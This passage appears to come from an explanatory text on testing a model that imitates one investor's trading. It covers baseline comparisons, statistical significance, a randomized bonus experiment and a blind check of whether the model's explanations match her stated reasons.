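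The broker compares these predictions with a persistence baseline. Only the days when exactly one of the two is right help separate them. If there are 28 such days and the clone is right on 20, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time. If it is right on only 16, the gap could easily be luck. If her trading days come in runs, even 20 out of 28 is weaker evidence than it looks.

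Six trades on the same day should count as one observation, because they share the same market news. Barton and colleagues found that treating each trade as independent made their margins of error about 2.5 times too small. The broker should also run the clone twice on identical inputs to see how much its predictions vary by chance.

Next, on 30 randomly chosen occasions out of 60, the broker offers her $200 for each winning stock that she keeps until the end of the month. Selling on those occasions costs her $200, as in the tax example, but she can't lose money by taking part. The clone's training data contains no bonuses, so it predicts about nine sales in each group of 30. A model that infers her goals, and assumes she cares about the money, predicts about nine sales without the bonus and about one with it. Both predictions must be recorded before the first offer.

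If she sells nine stocks in each group, the broker should ask whether she noticed the bonus before concluding that she sells out of habit. If the goal-based model is right, the bonuses will cost the broker about $5,700. She might sell a winner that has no bonus to avoid losing the bonus on another, which would exaggerate the effect. Offering the bonus on all her winners in randomly chosen months would prevent this, but the test would take longer.

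The clone's explanations need a separate test because He and colleagues found that a model can predict whether someone trades without identifying why. On 40 days when the investor trades, she writes down her reason that evening, before later prices can affect her memory. She then sees two of the clone's explanations, one for that day's trade and one for another of her trades in the same direction, with names and dates removed. She picks the one that better matches her reason. If the clone has learned only her general style, both explanations should match about equally well, and she should pick the right one about 20 times. A score of 27 or more would be good evidence that the clone's explanations reflect something specific to each decision.

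The explanations she chooses can also be wrong. She may choose ones that say she sells to lock in gains whatever the cost, then stop selling when the broker offers the bonus. In that case the broker should trust her behaviour over her explanations and ask her about the difference.
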